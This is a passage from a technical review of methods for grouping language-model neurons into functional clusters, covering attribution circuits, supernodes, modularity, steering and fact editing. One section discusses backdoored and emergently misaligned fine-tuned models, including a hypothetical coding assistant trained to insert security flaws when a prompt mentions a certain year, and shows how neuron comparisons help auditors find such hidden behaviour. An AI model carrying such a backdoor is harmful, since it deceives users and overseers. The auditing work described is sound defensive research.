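*φ* = −average of (score without both − score without *i* − score without *j* + full score)

Suppose the full score is 10 and each neuron helps to raise it. The table shows three ways in which two neurons could interact.

| Relation between the neurons | Without *i* | Without *j* | Without both | *φ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
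| Separate contributions | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Each is useless without the other | 6 | 6 | 6 | −4 |

If either neuron can replace the other, ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant, and the loss of 4 points appears only when both are ablated together. Ablating either neuron causes the full loss if each is useless without the other, so adding the two separate results counts the same loss twice.

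Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy. But for neurons that raise the score, the formula reverses the signs, so interchangeable neurons get a positive value. To find interactions where they first arise, the researchers compute the score right after the layer they are studying, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. Because each neuron adds its own separate term to the stream, the effects of two neurons in the same layer always add up under this definition, and *φ* is always 0. The non-zero values presumably come from a step that the definition omits, such as normalisation before the score.

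The method for forming groups comes from the theory of hedonic games, in which each player's preferences depend only on who else is in its group. A neuron's score for a group is its average *φ* with its three best partners there. The algorithm samples 800,000 candidate groups of 2 to 10 neurons, keeps the best tenth, and records each neuron's preferred partners. When it finds a set of neurons whose preferred partners are all inside the set, it makes them a group, called a coalition, and repeats with the remaining neurons. The aim is a stable division, in which no set of neurons would all score higher in a new group of their own. A theorem guarantees approximate stability with enough samples, but the number required grows with the square of the number of neurons. For a Llama layer that square is about 206 million, so 800,000 samples may be too few for the guarantee to apply.

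Chowdhury and colleagues also tried a second measure that needs no ablation. It favours pairs of neurons that fire together but have output vectors in different directions:

*φ* = (1 − |cosine of the output vectors|) × correlation of the activations

The coalitions were tested by ablating one at a time and measuring the drop in NDCG, a ranking-quality score from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned relevance models score about 0.75 before ablation.

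| How the groups were formed | Llama | Mistral | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-means on activations | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Coalitions, second measure | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Coalitions, ablation measure | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

However one interprets *φ*, these results show that the coalitions contain neurons that matter for ranking, but not that those neurons cooperate. A group of individually important neurons would also cause a large drop, and the quick approximation used to compute *φ* gives larger values to neurons with stronger activations. Comparing the coalitions with equally large groups of the individually most important neurons would help distinguish cooperation from individual importance.

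The researchers also found that the average synergy within a group was between −0.13 and −0.23 for K-means groups, about 0 for random groups and 0.09 to 0.16 for the coalitions from the ablation measure. They conclude that neurons with similar activity tend to do overlapping work. Because of the problem with the sign, it is safer to conclude only that such neurons interact differently from random ones.

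### Neurons that produce a particular answer

The methods so far look for groups across many texts. Arora and colleagues start from an answer and trace the neurons that contributed to it. They give each neuron an attribution score:

attribution = activation × change in the answer's score per unit of activation

Computing the second factor exactly for every neuron would be slow, so a method called RelP approximates it. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the SiLU function, as fixed multipliers for a given text. One backward pass through the network then gives the attribution of every neuron. A gated neuron needs a further correction because it multiplies two inputs. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but adding up each input times its effect gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves these attributions so that they add up to 6.

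Arora and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and left out 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many positions. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups.

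| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "State" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that these neurons represent the result of the first step, from city to state, while other neurons represent the request for a capital. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single "Say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

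The labels are less certain for the circuit as a whole, because the 23 neurons are only some of the 257 that passed the threshold. Some of the other 234 may belong to the same steps but have descriptions that don't reveal it. Choosing neurons by their descriptions also brings back some of the problems that attribution was meant to avoid.

### Clustering neurons by their causes and effects

*ADAG* (2026), by the same team, replaces the manual selection. It traces circuits for a set of related prompts and gives each neuron two profiles. The input profile records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile records how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. Both profiles can capture links between distant tokens, which ordinary exemplars tend to miss. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain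 a neuron's firing only in the first three layers.

For two neurons, the method computes the cosine similarity *a* of their input profiles and *c* of their output profiles. It sets any negative value to zero and combines them into

similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, the similarity is 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6. If *c* is negative, the similarity is 0, no matter how close the inputs are. This separates neurons that respond to the same thing but push the answer in opposite directions, a pattern the researchers often observed. The method averages the similarity over the prompts where both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to sort the neurons into a chosen number of supernodes.

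With 16 clusters on the capitals questions, only 0.1% of pairs of neurons within a cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for K-means. But the clusters aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. Some neurons would therefore fit a neighbouring cluster almost as well.

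Language models then describe each supernode's average input and output profiles. On the groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic input descriptions had about the same simulation score as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78). The automatic output descriptions scored clearly higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

Ablating supernodes on the Dallas question gave results similar to those of Arora and colleagues, but without manual selection. The intact model answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the supernode "capital city first token", it answers "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" falls to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rises to 22.1%. Most of the 64 supernodes had little effect when ablated alone, so these large changes are unlikely to be a general effect of switching off neurons.

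The labels were less reliable on a harder prompt, which sometimes gets the same model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 supernodes. They then switched off or doubled each supernode on the original prompt and generated 50 answers. With no supernode changed, 28% of the answers contained harmful advice.

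| Label | Neurons | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the results well, since the model gives harmful advice far more often without those 13 neurons. (It also gives more incoherent answers, 21% instead of 5%.) But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, when one would expect it to become more common. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice instead of lowering it. This is probably because the output profiles cover only the first token of the reply, whereas the harmful advice comes later. A supernode's label can therefore accurately describe its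 immediate effect and still mislead someone who wants to control the whole answer.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in ways that matter for how one can use the groups.

| Method | Can groups overlap? | Can they span layers? | What do they depend on? | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules of neurons and texts | No | Yes | A varied collection of texts | None |
| Matrix factorisation | Yes | No | The texts used for the factorisation | Steering |
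| Coalitions | No | No | A fine-tuned model and its task | Ablation |
| Hand-sorted circuit | Not in the Dallas example | Yes | One question | Steering |
| Supernodes | No | Yes | A set of related prompts | Ablation and steering |

Modules suit a broad map of a model, but so far they show only which neurons are active together. Supernodes are a better starting point for changing a particular behaviour, because they include neurons from all layers and separate opposing effects. But they cover only neurons that mattered for the traced prompts, and the same neurons could form different groups on another task. Matrix factorisation is the only one of these methods designed to let a neuron belong to several groups. The modes of Tigges and colleagues instead divide a single neuron's firings.

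### When descriptions and joint work disagree

The "State" group in the Dallas circuit contains six neurons whose descriptions all concern states. One responds mainly to English, another responds to several languages, a third has a broader meaning, and a fourth concerns statehood. Steering all six together didn't change the model's top answer. The descriptions cover what activates the neurons and don't show how much the model relies on them for this question.

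Neurons with unrelated descriptions can also have the same function. One of the three "Say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'", so a search for cities or capitals wouldn't find it, although it contributes to the same answer as the other two.

Arithmetic gives clearer examples. Arora and colleagues traced the same model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contribute only when the sum ends in a particular digit. One such neuron almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from the rest, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Another does the same for sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. Both years end in 7, which hints at the neuron's role in addition, but clustering by meaning would probably put it with history.

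Neurons that depend on one another may still belong in different groups. The Dallas neurons and the "Say Austin" neurons contribute to the same answer, but at different steps. *ADAG* separates such neurons because their causes and effects differ, while a method based on shared activity could group them together if they tend to be active on the same texts. A researcher needs separate groups to change one step, but needs the whole circuit to find everything involved in the answer.

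## What the groups show about a model's structure

A clustering algorithm will divide neurons into groups even if the model has no such organisation. The groups reveal more about the model if they lie in particular layers, persist through further training, and damage the associated ability when removed. Gu and colleagues checked all three for their four categories of neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) then tested on a much larger scale whether models use different neurons for different abilities.

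### Where the groups lie

Gu and colleagues labelled each neuron by the kind of text that activates it most strongly. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar shares of the four categories, though Qwen has more neurons for translation, math and code and fewer general ones. The shares are hard to interpret on their own because chance alone would give each specialised label to 18–25% of neurons, depending on how the rule treats ties. The difference between the models is more informative because both ran on the same 1,200 texts.

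The models also differ in where their translation neurons are. Qwen has more of them in its early layers, which Gu and colleagues guess is because it trained on more Chinese text. If many of these neurons only detect Chinese characters, Qwen recognises Chinese in its early layers and may translate it elsewhere.

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the model's answers instead. They used 46 tasks from four domains: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and 9 on social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Every problem comes in two versions that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", for example, while "The key on the table" needs "is". For each neuron they computed

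attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × change in the right answer's lead per unit of activation

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activation increases the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron that detects the plural equally well but doesn't affect the verb has an attribution of 0. The researchers added up each neuron's attributions over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1% of the model's neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The six models they studied have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

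The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early layers. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first parses the text and then reasons about it. They may be right, but they measured attribution only at the last token before the answer, which could produce much the same pattern. In some language tasks the last token is the word that differs, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so even the first layer can respond to the difference. In "132 − 129 =" the last token is the equals sign in both versions, and the difference between the numbers reaches it only through attention. Early neurons that process the numbers at their own tokens would therefore not be counted.

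### How many neurons two tasks share

Two tasks from the same domain had an average intersection over union of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Since the sets are equally large, two tasks share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. The difference appeared in all six models. When the researchers clustered the tasks by shared neurons, without using the domain labels, the four clusters closely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, was 0.78.

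The 6% overlap is still far more than chance, since two random sets of this size would share only 0.1%. Within a domain, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could make them share neurons regardless of how the model solves them. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, from a model that compares the meanings of sentences, reached an index of only 0.39. When they controlled for this measure, being in the same domain still predicted a larger overlap, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for any of the cruder measures. Similar subject matter probably explains a good part of the overlap.

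These checks cover the prompts but not the answers. Many of the formal tasks have numerical answers, so a neuron that promotes a particular final digit, like the ones Arora and colleagues found, could contribute to sums, equations and the output of Python programs. The tasks would then share neurons for writing the answer, even if the model calculated it differently in each.

The researchers also ran the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which does well on the language tasks but fails the others. The analysis separated language from the other domains, but with the language tasks left out, the remaining domains were barely distinguishable. The data alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. However, GPT-2 is also smaller than the other models. It has 36,864 neurons, so the top 0.1% is only about 37 per task, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. An early training checkpoint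 of one of the large models would be a fairer comparison.

Earlier work had found this kind of specialisation in networks that were not designed with specialised parts. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 image network that split into one part for faces and another for objects. *The LLM Language Network* (2025) found language-selective units in 18 language models, but its results for reasoning and social abilities differed substantially between models.

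### What happens when a group is removed

Gu and colleagues tested their labels by switching off neurons in layer 13, near the middle of Qwen2.5-7B. They switched off 20% of the layer's code neurons, then 40%, and so on up to all of them, and measured the model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. For comparison, they switched off equal numbers of random neurons, averaging the results over three random draws. Switching off code neurons lowered the score more than switching off random ones. Math and translation neurons showed the same pattern on math and translation tests.

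The random control shows that the damage doesn't come merely from losing so many neurons, but it doesn't show that the damage is specific to code. Code neurons were chosen because they fire strongly on code, while a random set includes many neurons that barely fire on it and that the model can lose with little effect. The code neurons might also be important for everything else. Testing the model on translation after removing its code neurons would help settle this, but Gu and colleagues report only how removing each group affects the ability it was chosen for.

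If a fifth of the layer's neurons are code neurons, about a fifth of each random control set will be too, so the comparison understates how much the code neurons matter.

Han and colleagues ran the cross-test on all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on the other, replaced their activations with those they would have had on an alternative version of the problem with a different answer. If the second task depends on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

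| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, this domain's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is much better evidence of specialisation than a random control, because performance in the other domains would have dropped too if the neurons were important for everything. The average of 25.9 is somewhat inflated, though, because about two thirds of the same-domain pairs are pairs of formal tasks, which had the largest drop. If every domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between domains wasn't statistically significant in either direction.

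The language neurons look the most separate, but seven of the eight language tasks concern grammar, such as choosing between "boy" and "boys". The result shows that the model can do arithmetic without the neurons it uses to choose the right form of a word. It can't show that reasoning is independent of language more broadly, since the model has to understand the question first. The grammar tasks seem to rely on the same neurons, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) also found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*.

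Han and colleagues chose the four domains because each depends on a different network in the human brain, and they conclude that the models mirror the brain's organisation. For many of the 46 tasks, however, nobody has measured which brain network people use. The researchers acknowledge that they assigned these tasks to domains based on hypotheses.

### Groups after further training

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on math problems, programming and translation, then labelled the neurons of each version again. For all three tasks, most neurons in almost every layer kept their category, which suggests that a base model's labels remain useful for its fine-tuned versions.

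The cosine similarity between a neuron's weight vectors before and after fine-tuning was as high as 0.999. For two vectors of equal length with that similarity, the difference between them is about 4.5% of their length. With weights this close and the same 1,200 texts, the labels could hardly have changed much.

The training was also very light. The math dataset, GSM8K, has about 7,500 training problems, so two passes in batches of 128 took fewer than 120 updates, and the learning rate was low. The stability of the labels is useful to anyone who works with models fine-tuned this way, but it is weak evidence that labels would stay stable under heavier training.

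For contrast, Gu and colleagues looked at Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain the same base model, largely on code. The similarity was only about 0.4, which means that the difference between two vectors of equal length is slightly longer than the vectors themselves. But 0.4 is still well above the value for unrelated vectors, which would be very close to 0 with this many entries, so the extra training didn't replace the neurons entirely.

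A neuron's weights can change without its function changing, if the coordinates of the residual stream shift and the weights shift with them. Gu and colleagues don't report labels for this model, so their results don't show how many of these neurons kept their function. This would be easy to check, since labelling the model's neurons takes about a minute.

Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared the neurons of base models with those of fine-tuned versions that researchers had deliberately given some unwanted behaviour. Some versions had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. A third set came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up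 a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to that trait.

Suppose someone has trained a coding assistant to insert a security flaw whenever the prompt mentions the year 2031. An auditor checking the model for hidden behaviour may never try that year if they only test prompts. But if the training uses neurons that keep their existing functions, the auditor can list the neurons that changed most from the base model and read their descriptions. Finding neurons for future dates and for security flaws near the top would be a strong clue to the hidden behaviour. If fine-tuning had given these neurons new functions, the old descriptions would mislead the auditor.

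Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to build auditing methods that look for a trained-in behaviour in the weights, and they report that neurons help an auditor find such behaviours. The approach needs the base model as well as the fine-tuned one. It will probably work less well after long further training, because a list of changed neurons would narrow the search much less when nearly every neuron differs from the base version, as in Qwen2.5-Coder.

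### Specialised neurons or modules

The evidence supports the conclusion that some neurons matter much more to one kind of task than to others. Han and colleagues call the organisation they found modular, and Yu and colleagues use "modules" for groups of neurons active on the same texts. Both terms suggest more than the evidence supports, because "module" usually implies a part with a clear boundary that does its job largely by itself.

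The boundary is the first difficulty. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with smaller and larger sets of neurons.

| Neurons chosen per task | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Replacing the activations of the top 5% of neurons for one domain does almost as much damage to the other domains as replacing the top 0.1% did to that domain itself. The most influential neurons are the most specialised, and specialisation fades gradually below them, so the boundary of a "physical reasoning module" would depend on the choice of cutoff.

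The size of the drop also depends on how the neurons are ablated. The main experiment gave neurons activations that point to the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, setting the same neurons to their average activations instead reduced the drop within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The pattern across domains remained, but the model could usually still solve the problems. These neurons therefore carry information that decides the answer, but the model can often answer correctly without it, presumably because other neurons carry some of it too.

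To test whether a group can do its job alone, researchers keep the group and switch off the other MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for the choice between singular and plural verbs, and found that about 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough to make it. Their experiment left the attention layers intact, so the 200 neurons still depended on the rest of the model for information about the subject of the sentence. Han and colleagues didn't run this test for their four domains.

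It is also uncertain why the specialisation develops. One explanation for specialised regions in the brain is that they save energy, because fewer neurons are active at a time. Han and colleagues point out that nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. They suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another and let the model learn one skill without damaging another. This is plausible, but they studied models that were already trained and didn't test it.

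## Steering, editing and pruning a model by neuron group

If a group of neurons matters mainly to one kind of task, changing the group should mainly affect that task. Steering raises or lowers the neurons' activations while the model runs, and the effect ends when the steering stops. Editing changes the weights, so its effect lasts. Pruning deletes neurons to make the model smaller and reduce the compute it needs. A group can be accurate enough for one of these purposes but not for another.

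### Turning a cluster up or down

In October 2024, Transluce released its neuron descriptions along with an observability interface called Monitor. A user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question and selects part of the answer. Monitor lists the neurons that were unusually active there, or those that contributed most to the answer according to an attribution score. It then clusters the neurons by description, so the user sees a few subjects instead of hundreds of neurons and can strengthen or weaken a whole cluster. Choi and colleagues explain that written descriptions make this possible because software can search and cluster sentences.

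Transluce demonstrated the interface by asking Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, a question that many models got wrong at the time. Llama chose 9.11. The clusters for this answer included neurons for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and neurons for Bible verses. The Bible neurons may explain the error, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the Transluce team switched off neurons of this kind, Llama answered correctly.

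A single corrected answer is weak evidence for that explanation. The question has only two possible answers, so anything that disturbs the model enough might flip the answer. A better test uses many pairs of numbers, including some that have the same order whether they are read as verses or as decimals. For example, verse 9:7 comes after verse 9:3, and 9.7 is also larger than 9.3. Switching off verse neurons should correct the model's answers for pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 without changing its answers for pairs like 9.3 and 9.7. Switching off the same number of random neurons should not produce this pattern.

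Listing the neurons that are most active on the answer picks out those with the most reliable descriptions, but some of them may hardly affect the answer. Listing neurons by attribution picks out those that do affect it, but some of these are only weakly active, so their labels, and therefore their clusters, may be wrong for that text.

Strengthening a cluster's effect also takes more than increasing every activation in it, because a gated neuron can produce its effect through negative activations. Suppose a cluster has two neurons for "John". Neuron A raises the score of "John" by 1 for each unit its activation is below zero, and neuron B raises it by 1 for each unit above zero. On a text about the Gospels, their activations are −4 and 3, and on a text about gardening, both are 0.

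| Change | A and B, Gospel text | Effect on "John" | A and B, gardening text | Effect on "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4, 3 | +7 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Add 2 to each | −2, 5 | +7 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Double each | −8, 6 | +14 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Hold at −4 and 3 | −4, 3 | +7 | −4, 3 | +7 |
| Set each to zero | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Adding the same amount to both neurons has no effect, because the two changes cancel. Doubling their values strengthens an existing effect and doesn't change the gardening text. Holding them at fixed values makes the model more likely to mention John while giving advice on roses. Of the three methods, only holding the values fixed can introduce a subject that the prompt doesn't mention, but the change then applies everywhere.

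### Neurons compared with trained tools

Holding a neuron at a fixed activation adds the same vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at every token. People usually train steering vectors or compute them from labelled examples, but each neuron already has an output vector. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top passages, descriptions and J-lens output, and found that these neurons' output vectors, used directly, steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

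This result is better than expected, given how poorly Transluce's descriptions did in output tests. That is probably because Shone and Dunlap also looked at what each neuron contributes, so they could avoid neurons that respond to a subject without promoting it.

Strong steering can also produce striking changes that have little to do with a neuron's ordinary function. The makers of the *Neuron Persona Library*, a public database, pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B in both directions, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. The pushes were enormous: the strongest added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer. Even so, the figures give a useful baseline. If a group of supposed "identity" neurons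 changes who the model says it is, one should check how often random neurons do the same when pushed equally hard. (The database covers a single prompt, and a language model assigned the labels.)

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason to test a steering vector at the strength people will use. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so the output vectors of ordinary neurons may well behave more predictably. But steering by group means adding many output vectors at once, often at strengths that never occur naturally. Testing the neurons one at a time, or the whole group at low strength, doesn't establish what the group will do at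 full strength.

One can also read a neuron's activation without changing it. The simplest detector flags a text when the activation of a chosen neuron, or the average activation of a chosen group, passes a threshold. When Shone and Dunlap looked for harmful text this way, neurons mostly did better than searching for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still.

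Shone and Dunlap's detectors need no training or labels, so a poor choice of neurons would have shown in the comparison with keywords. Huang and colleagues' classifiers did almost as well with random neurons, because training could make up for a poor choice. The detectors are most attractive for a new kind of harmful text, when nobody has yet collected the examples that a classifier needs.

A neuron group that can detect a behavior may still be hard to steer with. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used the activations of "safety neurons" to predict whether a model's response would be harmful before the model had written any of it. It also found that many of these neurons matter for helpfulness, while the neurons for other abilities, such as reasoning, are distinct. Giving the shared neurons their activations from a model trained for helpfulness made the model less safe, and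 giving them their activations from a model trained for safety made it less helpful. Safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons, and turning the whole group up or down can't produce both, so steering the group takes more than knowing which neurons belong to it.

### Finding the neurons for one fact

Steering usually targets a subject or a style, but changing a single fact requires a much narrower group of neurons. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) describes QRNCA, a method that looks for a dozen or so neurons per question. They applied it mainly to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons.

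Earlier methods of this kind worked only for facts whose answer is a single token, as in "Paris is the capital of". To handle longer answers, Chen and colleagues turn each question into a multiple-choice one, with wrong options drawn from other answers in the same field, and tell the model to give only the letter. They use three differently worded prompts and shuffle the options so that a neuron tied to the letter B isn't mistaken for one tied to the fact.

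They then compute each neuron's attribution. For a gated neuron, they leave the gate alone and raise the up product *f* (the result of *w*_up · *z*) from zero to its real value in 16 steps:

attribution = *f* × average over the 16 steps of (change in the right answer's probability per unit of *f*)

Averaging over steps helps when the model is already sure of its answer. If the right answer has a probability of 99%, a slightly higher activation can hardly raise it, so the slope at the neuron's actual activation is close to zero even if the answer depends on that neuron. The slopes at lower activations show the neuron's contribution. Chen and colleagues add up the results for the three prompts and divide by the total for all neurons, so that results can be compared across questions.

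The neurons whose attribution is at least a fifth of the highest form the question's first, coarse cluster. Many of them turn up for almost any question, so the method multiplies each neuron's attribution by

log(number of questions / (number of questions whose cluster contains the neuron + 1))

With 552 questions, a neuron in 2 clusters gets a factor of log(184), and a neuron in 137 clusters gets log(4). At equal attribution, the first scores nearly four times as high as the second. Search engines use a similar rule to give rare words more weight than common ones. Finally, the method takes the 20 neurons with the highest scores and drops any that appear in over 30% of clusters. The dropped neurons promote tokens such as "and", the names of months, or the option letters B and C. About 13 to 15 neurons per question remain on average.

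Chen and colleagues tested the neurons on 552 questions from six high-school subjects and on 600 questions in six languages about facts such as where someone was born or where a company has its headquarters. They either doubled the up product of the chosen neurons or set it to zero. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Questions and change | Random neurons | Most active neurons | Earlier attribution method | QRNCA |
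|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, doubled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 12.6 |
| Subjects, zeroed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Languages, doubled | 0.2 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Languages, zeroed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 24.8 |

About 13 neurons out of 352,256 can determine an answer. The most active neurons had no more influence on the answer than random ones, which suggests that grouping neurons by activation alone can be misleading. However, QRNCA fails more often than it works as a way to edit knowledge. Over 80% of the answers on school subjects survived the loss of the neurons chosen for them.

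Flipping an answer is also less than most people mean by editing a fact. Zeroing can make the model stop choosing the right option, but the user can't choose what it says instead. Doubling helps the model towards the right answer, but the user must already know that answer to compute the attributions.

To measure side effects, Chen and colleagues compared the average change in the right answer's probability on the chosen questions with the change on questions from unrelated fields. For languages, the change on the chosen questions was 41.2 times as large when they doubled the neurons and 36.0 times as large when they zeroed them. For school subjects, the ratios were only 4.4 and 5.6, so unrelated questions changed roughly a fifth as much as the chosen ones. The neuron groups for subjects also overlapped more, with any two sharing 35% to 49% of their neurons, compared with 2% to 13% for any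 two languages.

Chen and colleagues infer that models tend to store concepts from several subjects in one neuron. The shared neurons may instead relate to something all the school questions have in common, such as English exam phrasing. The control questions also come only from other fields, so they wouldn't show whether changing the neurons for a question about photosynthesis damaged the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. Evaluating an edit to one fact requires testing neighbouring facts too, such as those about respiration.

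### From activations to weights

QRNCA changes activations, but its changes are easy to make permanent. Doubling every number in *w*_up doubles the neuron's activation on every text, and setting *w*_up to zero removes the neuron. The drawback is that a permanent change applies to all later texts, including those on which nobody has measured its effect.

A weight edit can also add something new. In the autumn of 2026, a widely read blog post described how GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it, by writing a short program that changed some of the model's MLP output weights. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argues that the edit amounts to steering. Astra found that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself. It built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, and its edit pushes the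 activations along that direction by an amount that depends on what the model is processing.

The equivalence follows from the way an MLP layer adds up its neurons. If neuron *i* has activation *a*_i and output vector *v*_i, the layer adds the sum of *a*_i*v*_i to the stream. Now replace each output vector with *v*_i + *s*_i*d*, where *d* is the steering direction and *s*_i is a number for each neuron. Then

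new output = old output + (sum over neurons of *s*_i*a*_i) × *d*

Suppose the layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, and *s* is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. The edit adds 1.5*d* to the stream. If the first neuron is silent, the edit adds nothing. The values *s*_i therefore determine when the edit steers the model, and *d* sets the direction. ZhiW improved on Astra's edit by training the part that determines when to steer. A functional group could fill this role instead. For example, if *s*_i were above zero only for neurons that fire on legal text, the edit would act mainly on legal text. This would require good descriptions of the inputs that activate the group, but *d* could come from any source.

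### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

Methods like QRNCA assume that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. Two earlier works challenged this. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence and then restores the activations of one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the right answer. They then edited the same facts at various layers. The tracing results for a fact hardly predicted which layer would be best for editing it. Which layer they edited predicted the edit's success far better, regardless of the fact. The link between tracing results and editing success stayed weak when they tried other goals, such as erasing the fact.

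Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether "knowledge neurons" hold facts. They showed that the methods for finding and changing these neurons worked just as well on grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". Edits to facts often failed to carry over to other statements that should change with them. For example, a model that has learned a new capital for a country should also name that country when given the city. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons hold patterns of wording more than knowledge.

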